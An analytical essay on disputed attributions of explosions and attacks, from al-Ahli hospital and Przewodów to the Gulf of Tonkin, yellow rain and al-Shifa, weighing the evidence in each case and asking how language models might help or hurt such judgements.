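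HOLO's *Forensic Architecture Weighs In On al-Ahli Hospital Explosion* (2023) quotes the group's view that fragment marks to the southwest and a shallow channel entering the crater from the northeast indicated that the munition came from the northeast. Human Rights Watch found neither the furrow nor the sideways spray that an artillery shell leaves when it lands at a low angle, and thought the splatter showed a steep fall. A failed rocket may tumble and come down from almost any side, so its final direction does not necessarily point back to the launcher.

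The sound evidence comes from a phone video filmed 160 metres from the hospital. Earshot, an audio investigation group, analysed the Doppler effect, which raises the pitch of an approaching object and lowers it as the object moves away. A source flying straight at a phone at 200 metres per second sounds about 2.4 times as high as it would at rest. If the pitch drops before the blast, the object probably passed the phone on its way to the hospital, coming from roughly the phone's side of the building.

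Earshot concluded that the munition probably came from the east, while Israel said the rocket had come from the southwest. But a single microphone can't distinguish a path on its left from the mirror-image path on its right, and a failing motor changes pitch for reasons unrelated to its path. An American acoustics expert told CNN that the waveform contained no directional information. Earshot's director, Lawrence Abu Hamdan, told NPR, in WNYC's *Questions still swirl around Al Ahli Arab Hospital blast in Gaza*, that the analysis made a western origin less probable but couldn't rule it out.

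Earshot was more definite about the army's recording of the two Hamas operatives. It found that the voices had been recorded on separate channels and edited together, and said this disqualified the recording as credible evidence. Separate channels alone prove little, since an intercept can capture each end of a call separately. But the speakers also placed the launch in a cemetery behind the hospital, whereas the army's map showed a site several kilometres away, and CNN found no sign of a launch site in the cemetery. The recording therefore deserves very little weight. A misfired rocket may still have hit the hospital, since a government can present poor evidence for a true claim.

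### Rocket, shell or bomb

An Israeli strike was a reasonable first guess. Israel's military reported dropping over 6,000 bombs during the war's first seven days, about 860 a day. It also counted 450 Palestinian rockets that fell inside Gaza over 11 days, about 41 a day. On those figures alone, an unexplained explosion in Gaza was about 20 times more likely to come from an Israeli bomb than from a stray rocket.

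The crater reverses those odds, because nearly all the munitions behind the twenty-to-one figure would have left a much larger one. Human Rights Watch measured it from photographs at about 90 by 60 centimetres and 30 to 40 centimetres deep. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, said that the smallest guided bomb of the type Israel uses leaves a crater three metres across. An expert at Armament Research Services expected a 155-millimetre shell that explodes on contact to leave one about 5 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep.

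Among Israel's smaller weapons, shells that explode in the air dig no deep crater, and Channel 4 News, a British programme, did not rule them out. But such a shell should have left fragment holes in the roofs of the parked cars, and the experts didn't see that damage. Helicopters and drones fire small missiles, but Human Rights Watch found none of the regular fragment marks that common Israeli models such as the Hellfire and Spike leave. It also heard a motor in the phone video, which is evidence against both bombs and shells. Israeli jets were nearby, dropping flares within seconds of the blast, but the group found no evidence that they had fired the munition.

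The claim that a Palestinian rocket hit the hospital has several incompatible versions. A European military source quoted in France 24's *Gaza hospital blast was caused by misfired rocket, says European military source* (2023) thought the hole at the hospital fitted a rocket of about 107 millimetres with a 5-kilogram warhead. Common rockets of that size fly only about eight kilometres, so they could not have been part of the barrage Hamas said it was firing at the Israeli city of Ashdod at the time. Human Rights Watch instead thought that a larger rocket with some fuel left could have killed many people in a packed courtyard.

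### Was there fuel left?

Leftover fuel would explain how such a small crater came with such a large fire. Forensic Architecture tracked all 17 visible rockets in the barrage that Israel blamed and found that each stopped flaring about 4 kilometres west of the hospital, after covering a similar distance and reaching 500 to 630 metres per second. An anonymous rocket expert told the group that this meant the fuel had run out. If so, none of the 17 could have spilled burning propellant over the car park.

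This is the strongest objection to the failed-rocket account, but it applies to only some versions of that account. A rocket can break apart or lose its fins after its motor burns out, and an explosives specialist told CNN that hot fragments had probably ignited fuel in the parked cars. The munition might also have been a rocket that the cameras missed. Human Rights Watch warned that the rockets are visible only for the first seconds after launch, so nobody knows where each one went after that.

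The barrage began about 43 seconds before the hospital blast, from a site about 5 kilometres away, and the *Times* counted about 25 seconds between the last launch and the blast. A rocket still travelling at 500 metres per second would have crossed the last 4 kilometres in 8 seconds, so any rocket from this barrage that hit the hospital must have slowed sharply or climbed steeply before falling. The missile expert Markus Schiller estimated that a rocket that fell short would take 25 to 40 seconds, which fits the timing. This is only weak evidence that a rocket caused the blast, because the timing could be the same if the barrage and the blast were unrelated.

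### Why capable teams diverged

The Al Jazeera clip caused much of the early confusion. On 19 October Al Jazeera argued that it showed Israel intercepting a Palestinian rocket. Israel's supporters and critics therefore both wrongly believed that Palestinians had fired the missile, and disagreed only about why it exploded. Al Jazeera's analysis also used footage from the Tel Aviv area, apparently the same livestream that later settled the question, but misread it. The AP's six experts had all assessed the same misleading footage, so their agreement was weaker evidence than six independent opinions would have been.

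Although the AP dropped the clip, its November update still cited a video from the Israeli village of Netiv Ha'asara. The video shows a barrage of rockets and then a large explosion. *Le Monde* had concluded in October that this was a different explosion, more than 20 seconds before the one at the hospital.

Physical evidence might have settled the matter, but outsiders never saw any. Garlasco said that in 20 years of investigating war crimes he had never seen a site without weapon remnants. Remnants probably existed here too, since Human Rights Watch found a photograph of Gaza's explosives police working at the crater that evening, and a witness said Interior Ministry staff had taken all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised to show the remnants to the world, but another, Ghazi Hamad, said on 22 October that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water".

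Hamas had strong reason to display an Israeli fragment, so its failure to do so is evidence for a Palestinian rocket. It isn't conclusive, because officials in a bombarded city can lose evidence, and a Hamas leader blamed the fighting for delays in the ministry's inquiry. Israel was also keeping foreign reporters out of Gaza, so they couldn't look for fragments themselves. In Jabalya in 2021, Human Rights Watch visited the site of a deadly explosion and saw remnants before attributing it to a misfired rocket.

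News organisations also had to decide how much to conclude from the evidence they had. The AP and CNN published within four days, before they had checked the Bat Yam footage. AFP's *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023), from the same week, reports that the analysts it interviewed did not definitively rule out any scenario, so AFP had no conclusion to withdraw. The American and French intelligence agencies told the AP in November that their assessments had not changed. Because neither published its evidence, outsiders can't tell how much those assessments relied on the clip.

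A failed Palestinian rocket remains the most likely cause, given the small crater, the sound of a motor and the missing remnants. But the case for it is much weaker than it looked on 21 October, and no public evidence identifies which group would have fired such a rocket.

### What a chatbot could have repeated

A language model with web search could have given a fluent answer on any of these dates, but only by repeating what others had published. On the evening of 17 October it would have reported an Israeli airstrike and 500 dead, and the next day two competing accusations and an army statement that there was no crater. By 23 October it would have found that the AP, CNN, *The Wall Street Journal* and the American, French, Canadian and British governments all favoured a misfired rocket. It might have presented these as seven confirmations, although the three news organisations had relied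 on the same clip. After 24 October it could have reported that the clip was unrelated. After 26 November it could have added that the munition was probably a rocket, though who launched it was unknown, and from February 2024 that the propellant theory was disputed.

The decisive information on 21 October was in a livestream that hardly anyone had written about. An AI model given both videos might have helped match landmarks between them, but somebody first had to realise that the second camera mattered.

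Corrections don't always reach the copies that a search finds. The website of WGCU, a Florida broadcaster, still carries the first Associated Press analysis, with the Al Jazeera clip as its key evidence. CNN's revised article explains that the projectile in the clip probably came from Israel, but still states near the top that a rocket from Gaza "broke up midair". A model that quotes that sentence would repeat the error even though it cites a corrected page accurately.

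## How governments have blamed the wrong party

The teams that disagreed about al-Ahli mostly worked from the same public videos, so outsiders could find some of their mistakes within days, but a government's mistakes can last for decades when it relies on secret intercepts or samples. In 1964, 1981 and 1998, the United States made accusations based on secret evidence that was either wrong or much weaker than officials claimed. Each time, people inside the government had doubts before the public heard any.

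### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in international waters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) notes that nobody doubts this attack. On the night of 4 August, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a later study by National Security Agency historian Robert Hanyok, compared 122 intelligence reports on the incidents with the official account and concluded that no attack took place on 4 August. North Vietnam's navy was busy salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

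The alarm began when a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted an order and sent out an urgent warning of an operation against the destroyers. But the message named no target, the Marines had only the first part of it, and the phrase they read as "military operations" can also mean a long march or voyage. A navy post in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling and gave it a lower priority, so its version came out two hours after the shooting had stopped. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, did not know that the attack was the Marines' interpretation of the message, and treated their warning as an intercepted plan.

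The destroyers then fired at radar contacts that appeared for a few sweeps and vanished. Their crews reported more than two dozen torpedoes, but the sonar was picking up the turbulence of the ships' own propellers, reflected off their rudders in sharp turns. Navy pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Within an hour of the action ending, Herrick reported that it "leaves many doubts", though he still thought there had been an attempted ambush at the start. He suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

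President Johnson approved air strikes within three hours of the last shot. At 14:33 Washington time, while officials were still arguing about Herrick's doubts, the NSA issued a translation that looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. Its key sentence was "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". Hanyok found several things wrong with it:

- The post in the Philippines had translated the passage as "two comrades", which probably referred to men killed on 2 August. Nobody has explained the change to "ships", and the Vietnamese text is missing from the archives.
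- The message was ready for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Someone had to write it, relay it and encrypt it by hand, so its contents probably dated from before the shooting.
- The NSA had joined two separate messages. The second described aircraft falling into the sea, and its writer had probably seen American flares.

The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff based their conclusion that evening on five points. Two of them came from this one translation. A third was an admiral's judgement that an attack had occurred, which relied on the available reports and added no new observation. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases the next day, and Congress soon passed a resolution that Johnson used as legal justification for the war.

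The doubts inside the NSA did not reach the people who needed them in usable form. Fewer than ten people staffed its crisis centre, in shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year out of language school. They weren't sure whether the message concerned 2 August or 4 August, and settled it with what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". Two days later the NSA reported in a summary that the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had attacked. The chronology it compiled that October used only 6 of 59 relevant reports, and the agency later relied on it to answer Congress. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that his staff knew the navy's information was bad but had orders to give the facts without commenting on the evidence.

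Hanyok found no conspiracy, and thought that the staff involved were trying to support the navy's claim. In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), NSA's policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. He noted that the October chronology had a tiny readership, that Johnson's experts had told the president the word might mean "comrades", and that McNamara later testified that the intercepts had not been the deciding factor. Hanyok responded in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Giles is right that a chronology from October can't have misled anyone in August. But he also stressed that the agency distributed its August reports widely, and one of them contained the word "irrefutably".

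In a similar incident six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike, but this time they ordered a search first. The search found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate.

Outsiders questioned the August attack within a few years, but the intercepts stayed secret for four decades. Hanyok published his study in a classified NSA journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification, senior NSA officials tried to block the study's release because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The study came out in late 2005, after *The New York Times* had reported the delay.

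### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. He had three kinds of evidence. Refugees, many of them from the Hmong minority that had fought for the CIA in Laos, described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain. They also handed over leaves and stones with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in some of the samples.

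In January 1982, however, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined the spots under a microscope and found that they were mainly pollen. American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen to hold the poison in victims' lungs. Then Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots had the same mixture of pollen, which would be very odd for a manufactured weapon. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984 the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and two bee experts watched wild honeybees in Thailand shower about an acre with droppings while flying too high to be seen easily. Meselson and Robinson (2008) add in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that Chinese villagers had made the same mistake in 1976 and had also called the spots "yellow rain".

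The bees explain the spots but not the toxins that the Minnesota laboratory reported, which Meselson and Robinson think were false positives. The laboratory had handled large amounts of the same toxins for years, and a trace left on glassware could contaminate a sample. It reported 143 parts per million of one toxin in its strongest sample. The US Army's laboratory and Porton Down could both detect a few parts per million, and neither found any in their portions. The army tested 251 environmental samples without a single positive. The positive blood tests were even less plausible. Monkeys injected with the toxin cleared its breakdown product from their blood within about six hours, but refugees had walked for weeks before anyone took a sample.

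Many of the interviews were also unreliable. In 1979 an army team spoke only to refugees whom its Hmong interpreters had picked as eyewitnesses, and the second question on its list was "Where were you when it happened?" A joint State and Defense Department team that began work in Thailand in 1983 interviewed some of the witnesses again. One man who had claimed to see gas attacks "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened and had never seen any sign of one.

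A US Air Force pilot re-interviewed the best-known defector, a Lao pilot, and concluded in January 1981 that the defector's rockets had very probably not carried gas. Haig still used the defector's original story in a report to Congress 14 months later. CIA officers questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers and found nothing to support the charge. One of the officers, Merle Pribbenow, later wrote that the agency's analysts and senior policymakers "did not like the answer we gave them". The joint team cabled Washington in November 1985 that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion, but the government never published this. Meselson obtained the cables through freedom of information requests.

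The yellow rain accusation led to no bombing, but it lasted. According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), the U.S. administration repeated it in that year's report on Soviet breaches of arms control treaties. According to *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), Washington had still not withdrawn the charge, and three of the government analysts behind it stood by it, including Sharon Watson, who first proposed the toxin theory.

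Defenders of the yellow rain accusation have some reasonable points. Bees can't explain the reports from Afghanistan, although Robert Gates conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director that the CIA's charge there had been false. A naval researcher found that the toxins disappear from leaves within a week, which might explain why later tests found nothing, but Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment has shown them decaying in stored samples. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), reviewed 8,529 declassified pages and remained confident that chemical or toxin attacks had occurred. They found that refugee reports up to 1982 matched intelligence on battles or flights more than 60 per cent of the time.

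That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Hmong really were under air attack, and frightened people would link spots on a roof to the last aircraft they had heard. Katz and Singer also admit that they can't specify the agent, its origin or who was responsible, so even the best defence of the theory does not support what Haig said in 1981.

An audit of the original laboratory records, which Meselson and Robinson have asked for, should settle one factual dispute about the blood evidence. They cite an internal American report in which 24 of 146 unexposed people tested positive, which would invalidate that evidence. Katz and Singer write that every control tested negative and that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive. The two papers may well be describing the same 146 people under different labels.

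### One soil sample in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. On 20 August American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan's capital that made much of the country's medicine. The United States had correctly blamed al-Qaeda for the bombings, but it made the mistake of claiming, on very thin evidence, that the factory was making an ingredient of the nerve agent VX for the group's leader, Osama bin Laden.

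The physical evidence was a single soil sample that a CIA agent had collected outside the factory and that tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Tucker notes that no neutral laboratory had confirmed the result, and that nobody had tested control samples to rule out other explanations, such as a pesticide residue, or verified the sample's chain of custody. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample could show only that the chemical had been there months before the strike.

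After the strike, the factory's owner, Salah Idris, hired a Boston University chemist, Thomas Tullius, to supervise new tests. Tullius found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product at 13 spots in the ruins, including an intact septic tank that had collected chemicals from the whole plant, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). Idris paid for the study and had an interest in the result, but the septic tank finding is hard to explain if the plant had been producing EMPTA in quantity.

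The 9/11 Commission later reported that Mary McCarthy, an official at the National Security Council, had warned nine days before the strike that the government needed "much better intelligence" on the factory. The State Department's intelligence bureau also doubted the evidence. James Risen, quoted in *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*, reported in *The New York Times* that the bureau's analysts took their doubts to its head, Phyllis Oakley. Risen also reported that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and a deputy encouraged the analysts to drop a critical report they were drafting after the strike.

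In April 2000 President Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000) was drafted for the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, to sign. By then McCarthy was helping to defend the strike. The reply listed the soil sample as physical evidence of chemical weapons activity, and separately listed the judgement that the factory belonged to Sudan's military-industrial corporation. Two pages later it said that the second point was "inferred from the soil sample", along with the corporation's work on chemical weapons and its links with bin Laden. If the sample was bad, much of the rest of the case was unreliable too. The draft also acknowledged that officials hadn't known Idris owned the plant when they bombed it.

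Some other evidence came from a defector who had managed money for bin Laden and said that bin Laden had invested in the factory. The New York Review of Books later argued that testimony by a former al-Qaeda member, Jamal al-Fadl, partly corroborated the claim that the group had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum. But al-Qaeda could have done that work anywhere in the city. In 1999, after Idris sued, the United States unfroze his assets without admitting a mistake.

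### Blaming Iran for Halabja

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, killing thousands of people. Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured the Iraqi Kurdish town. A week later the US State Department condemned Iraq but added that Iran might also have fired chemical shells. The United States was then giving Iraq intelligence for its war against Iran. Joost Hiltermann, who studied declassified American documents for a book about the attack, found that the department had instructed its diplomats to press the claim with allies that Iran shared the blame. In May the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq.

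The best evidence that Iran carried out the 1988 gas attack on Halabja was that some of the dead had blue lips. This suggested cyanide, which American analysts believed Iran used and Iraq didn't. But Iraq had tabun, a nerve agent made with cyanide, and impure tabun can release cyanide. Victims of nerve agents may also turn blue because they stop breathing. In 2003, Stephen Pelletiere, a former CIA analyst, was still defending the theory that Iran was responsible. In 2010, an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin, to death for the attack.

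Some analysts may have sincerely believed the cyanide argument, but it probably would not have spread so widely on so little evidence if it had implicated a country Washington was helping.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 concerned Iraq's weapons rather than an attack, but it is included here because it led to American intelligence agencies' current rules on wording, including the probability bands in ICD 203. The agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories came largely from about a hundred reports by one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The public version left out most of the dissent and turned many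 sentences that had begun "we judge" into statements of fact.

### Would software have caught the errors?

Governments have counted one source several times, as McNamara did with the translation, Berger's staff with the soil sample, and the agencies with Curveball. Software can make this worse because it can reword the same claim many times with little effort. The Demos test showed how easily one publisher can look like many sources. But this is the easiest fault for a program to catch. Every NSA translation had a serial number, so a simple script could have shown that two of McNamara's five points shared a serial number. That is an inference, and it depends on people keeping the numbers attached. The NSA left them out of its August 1964 summaries.

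**Filtering out contrary reports.** A language model could read all 59 of the NSA's reports in under a minute and list those that contradicted the claim of an attack, which a handful of exhausted linguists could not. But its answer depends on the request. On 6 August the NSA asked the intercept team on the *Maddox* for anything that "provides proof" of an attack. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that requests worded like that also skew which sources chatbots cite. The *Maddox* team replied that it had no proof, but the NSA didn't change its position, a problem that no search tool fixes.

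A model would probably also miss Hanyok's best argument, which was about missing evidence. The Americans intercepted North Vietnamese orders and tracking reports throughout the 2 August attack but nothing of the kind on 4 August. A model summarizing the available documents won't mention that these messages are missing unless somebody asks what ought to be there. Again, this is inference, since nobody seems to have tested models on such a case.

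Software looks more likely to do harm when officials want a particular conclusion in advance. *Intelligence Without Integrity* found that a leading request can sway even a very accurate model. An official who wants Iran to share the blame can now get a well-written case for that without having to persuade an analyst, who might at least have complained to a colleague. Katz and Singer suggested in 2007 that AI could extract evidence from large, mixed archives for cases like yellow rain, but warned that the researchers' own bias could greatly affect how they scored the evidence. Software that used those scores would reproduce the bias faster.

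An analyst can easily check a model for bias by giving it the same file twice with the countries' names swapped, as *Poli-Bias* did with invented scenarios. If the model's verdict on Halabja changes with the names even though the chemical evidence is the same, the analyst has learned something about the model and perhaps about the question.

Reports can lose their caveats as they are summarised. The Marines' guess about a target was being treated as a North Vietnamese plan by the time Herrick acted on it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 machine summaries with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly, and most models still did this when told to be accurate. Those models are now old, and science papers differ from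 intercepts, but repeated summarising gives the error several chances to occur. A second program could compare each summary with its source and flag missing caveats. That should work reasonably well, though it is untested on intelligence reports.

Translating a single word carries the same risk. A fluent translation hides the linguist's choice between readings, so a system that showed "ships" and "comrades" side by side, with the original Vietnamese, would be safer than one that picked the likelier reading. This might not have prevented the 1964 bombing. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that his experts had told him the phrase could mean either two boats or two men, but the bombing went ahead.

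## Deciding when to publish and when to retaliate

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was bombarding neighbouring Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. Unlike President Johnson in 1964, governments waited for better evidence before acting, although a leading news agency had already reported that the missile was Russian.

### Przewodów, hour by hour

The explosion happened at about 15:40 local time at a grain dryer in Przewodów, a village 7.5 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Ukraine's air force counted roughly 90 Russian cruise missiles that day (Cazalet, 2022, *Assessing the Causes of the Przewodów Incident*), so a stray Russian missile was a natural first guess.

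The Associated Press (AP) published that guess as a news alert within nine minutes. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs the exchange from internal messages. At 19:32 Polish time, a reporter told colleagues that, according to a senior US intelligence official, Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. An editor asked whether AP could send an alert or needed a second source. The reporter replied that the decision was above his pay grade, and later that he was at a doctor's appointment and knew nothing more. The alert went out at 19:41, and Semafor found no sign that anyone had looked for a second source.

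The AP's own policy should have stopped the story. Proto Thema's *AP fires reporter behind retracted Russian missiles story* (2022) quotes the rule that the agency "routinely seeks and requires more than one source when sourcing is anonymous". But the reporter had told editors that a senior manager had vetted the official, and they took this to mean that the manager had cleared the story. The manager had approved the same source for earlier stories but knew nothing about this one. IMI's *Associated Press reporter fired over erroneous story on Russian attack* quotes one editor as saying, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this." The official may well have accurately reported what colleagues in Washington mistakenly believed at that moment.

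Other outlets spread the claim within minutes. The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* reports that Reuters repeated the alert and Fox News separately cited an unnamed official. A CBS correspondent said on air that the missiles could be Russian or Ukrainian, but the network's tweet about his report began "RUSSIAN MISSILE STRIKE". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the explosion a Russian attack on collective security. DW's *Biden says 'unlikely' missile fired from Russia* (2022) reports that Poland raised the readiness of some military units, summoned the Russian ambassador, and considered asking for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened.

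Open-source analysts soon had better evidence than the AP. The Twitter account Ukraine Weapons Tracker recognised part of an engine nozzle in photographs of the debris that most likely came from a 5V55, an interceptor fired by the Soviet-designed S-300 air defence system. The number Twitter (now X) assigned to the post encodes the time it was posted, 22:23 in Poland, less than three hours after the alert. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2022) records that by 00:45 a participant in Twitter's correction scheme had rated a note citing similar identifications as helpful. The note was more careful than many headlines that night, adding that nobody had confirmed which side fired the missile or whether the strike was intentional.

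Some experts disagreed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish media* (2022) reports that two military experts looked at a picture of a fragment and thought it came from a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile. One of them was affiliated with Ukraine's defence ministry, which had an interest in the answer.

Identifying the missile as an S-300 did not establish who had fired it, because both armies used the system. Poland's foreign ministry announced that "a Russian-made missile" had fallen, which was easy to misread as a Russian attack. Cazalet points out that even "Russian-made" was premature, since a plant on the outskirts of Kyiv had also produced the 5V55 missile. Range was more informative, because the nearest Russian S-300 units were, according to Cazalet, more than 800 kilometres away. By comparison, a stray missile from a Syrian S-200, another Soviet-designed system, flew a little over 220 kilometres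 before landing in Cyprus in 2019. If the missile that fell in Poland was a 5V55, Ukraine had almost certainly launched it.

At 02:53 Polish time, after meeting NATO and G7 leaders in Bali, President Biden said the trajectory made it unlikely that the missile "was fired from Russia" (White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Explosion and Loss of Life* (2022)). Shortly after 06:00 the AP warned newsrooms that three US officials contradicted its story. Around midday NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably caused the explosion and there was no indication of a deliberate attack. The AP took the story offline only that evening, about a day after its original alert. Its correction still said that "the missiles were Russian-made" (quoted in Fox News' *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people* (2022)).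 By then officials had confirmed only one missile, and nobody had established where it was made.

In September 2023, Poland's experts reached the same conclusion as NATO. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*, they found that one interceptor hit its target while another flew on into Poland, where its self-destruct mechanism failed. Kyiv denied that the missile was Ukrainian but confirmed that its forces had tried to intercept a Russian projectile nearby around that time. The experts' report remains classified. Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* (2026) reports that the criminal inquiry was still suspended in October 2026 because Ukraine had not answered Polish requests for legal assistance.

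### What slowed the escalation

Governments could wait partly because the explosion was a single event. CEPA's *NATO next time a missile hits Poland* argues that there was no sustained attack on Poland and therefore ample time to check the data. Governments also had evidence that the AP's editors lacked. A NATO military official told CNN that alliance aircraft had tracked the missile and that NATO and Poland had received the radar data, according to The Kyiv Independent. In a less closely watched region, governments would probably not have had a radar track.

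Officials also declined to repeat the alert. The Pentagon said it had no information to corroborate the reports, and Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said there was no unequivocal evidence of who had fired. Jamestown Foundation's *NATO Demonstrates Renewed Cohesion in Resolute Response to Missile Strike* notes that Warsaw would not accuse anyone unless its investigation supported the accusation. The option of Article 4 consultations also helped, because it gave a government under pressure a serious response to consider that didn't involve force. In the end Poland did not request them.

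How close the episode came to war is unclear, but no public evidence suggests that any government prepared to strike Russia. Przewodów is therefore better evidence of how quickly a false attribution spreads than of a war narrowly avoided.

Poland was less careful in September 2025, when 21 Russian drones entered its airspace. Officials first said that a drone had probably hit a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola, and the government used the damage as evidence at the UN Security Council (Brussels Signal, *Poland embarrassed for misleading UN on damage from drone incursion*, 2025). A week after the incursion, a minister conceded that a missile from a Polish fighter had probably hit the house (Charlish, *Polish missile likely hit house during Russian drone incursion, says minister*, 2025). The drones were real, but the mistake gave Russia an easy way to cast doubt on the rest of Poland's case.

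Neither incident justifies assuming that the next missile in Poland will be friendly. After a Russian barrage on the night of 19 to 20 November 2026, Polish prosecutors found the remains of Kh-101s at three sites (Nasz Dziennik, *Sprawa trzech rosyjskich rakiet w prokuraturze w Lublinie*, 2026). Only Russia uses this missile, so identifying the weapon is much stronger evidence of who fired it than it was at Przewodów. Even so, Poland at first counted two missiles and probably a drone (Vivdych, *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old*, 2026).

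### Striking before the inspectors report

In Syria, the United States twice retaliated before international investigators had reported, and later findings supported its attribution both times. On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Less than three days later, American ships fired 59 Tomahawk missiles at Shayrat airbase. The joint UN-OPCW investigators reported in October 2017 that they were confident the Syrian government had released the sarin, but they had found no specific information confirming whether the attacking aircraft had flown from Shayrat.

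In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, a week after the attack on Douma. The OPCW attributed the attack to the Syrian air force almost five years later. The United States had also said that some information pointed to sarin, but the inspectors found no nerve agent. It therefore appears to have been right about the government responsible but wrong about one of the chemicals.

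Two correct accusations don't show that the decisions were safe. A government whose judgements are right only 80 per cent of the time would still get two in a row right 64 per cent of the time. The record should also include the 1998 strike on al-Shifa, which relied on one soil sample. The Syrian strikes were less dangerous because they were limited in scale and the planners took care to avoid Russian forces, which reduced the harm a mistake could do.

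### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to join a neutral investigation. On 7 May India bombed nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir without first publishing detailed evidence that the Pakistani state was involved. In July the United States designated the group it held responsible as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant organisation. The designation supports the accusation against the group, but it doesn't establish who ordered the attack, or whether anyone in Pakistan's government did.

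Fabricated media spread widely during the four days of fighting that followed. A deepfake video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. Grok misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

The documented effects on officials are modest given the volume of fakes. India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, said later that month that countering false narratives had taken about 15 per cent of the forces' time. India ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, and X complained that in most cases the government had not specified which posts broke the law. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister quoted a flattering headline from a fake newspaper front page in a speech to the Senate.

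There seems to be no documented case in this crisis of a fake changing a decision to fire. India had blamed Pakistan two weeks before most of these fakes appeared, so the fakes can't explain its first strikes. They took up officers' time, though, and gave the government a reason to restrict what its citizens could read, including accounts that might have corrected errors.

### How sure is sure enough to retaliate

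A simple calculation shows why waiting can be worth a great deal. Suppose that retaliating against the right party gains one unit, retaliating against the wrong party costs nine, and doing nothing scores zero. If p is the probability that the accused is responsible, the expected value of acting now is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is positive only if p is above 90 per cent. At 80 per cent, acting now is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so the government should hold back even though the accused is probably guilty.

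Suppose that two more days of investigation would leave the government 97 per cent sure four times in five, and only 12 per cent sure otherwise. These figures average 80 per cent, the government's current estimate, because a government that expected new evidence to raise its estimate on average should have raised it already. At 97 per cent, acting is worth 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.70. At 12 per cent, the government does nothing, which is worth zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, before subtracting any harm from the delay.

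If a late response deters less, the gain from a correct strike shrinks, but waiting still beats doing nothing unless that gain falls by about 72 per cent. Waiting can also be better than acting when confidence is already above the threshold. At 95 per cent confidence, acting now is worth 0.5. If two more days would raise confidence to 99 per cent about 95 times in 100 and lower it to 12 per cent otherwise, waiting is worth about 0.86.

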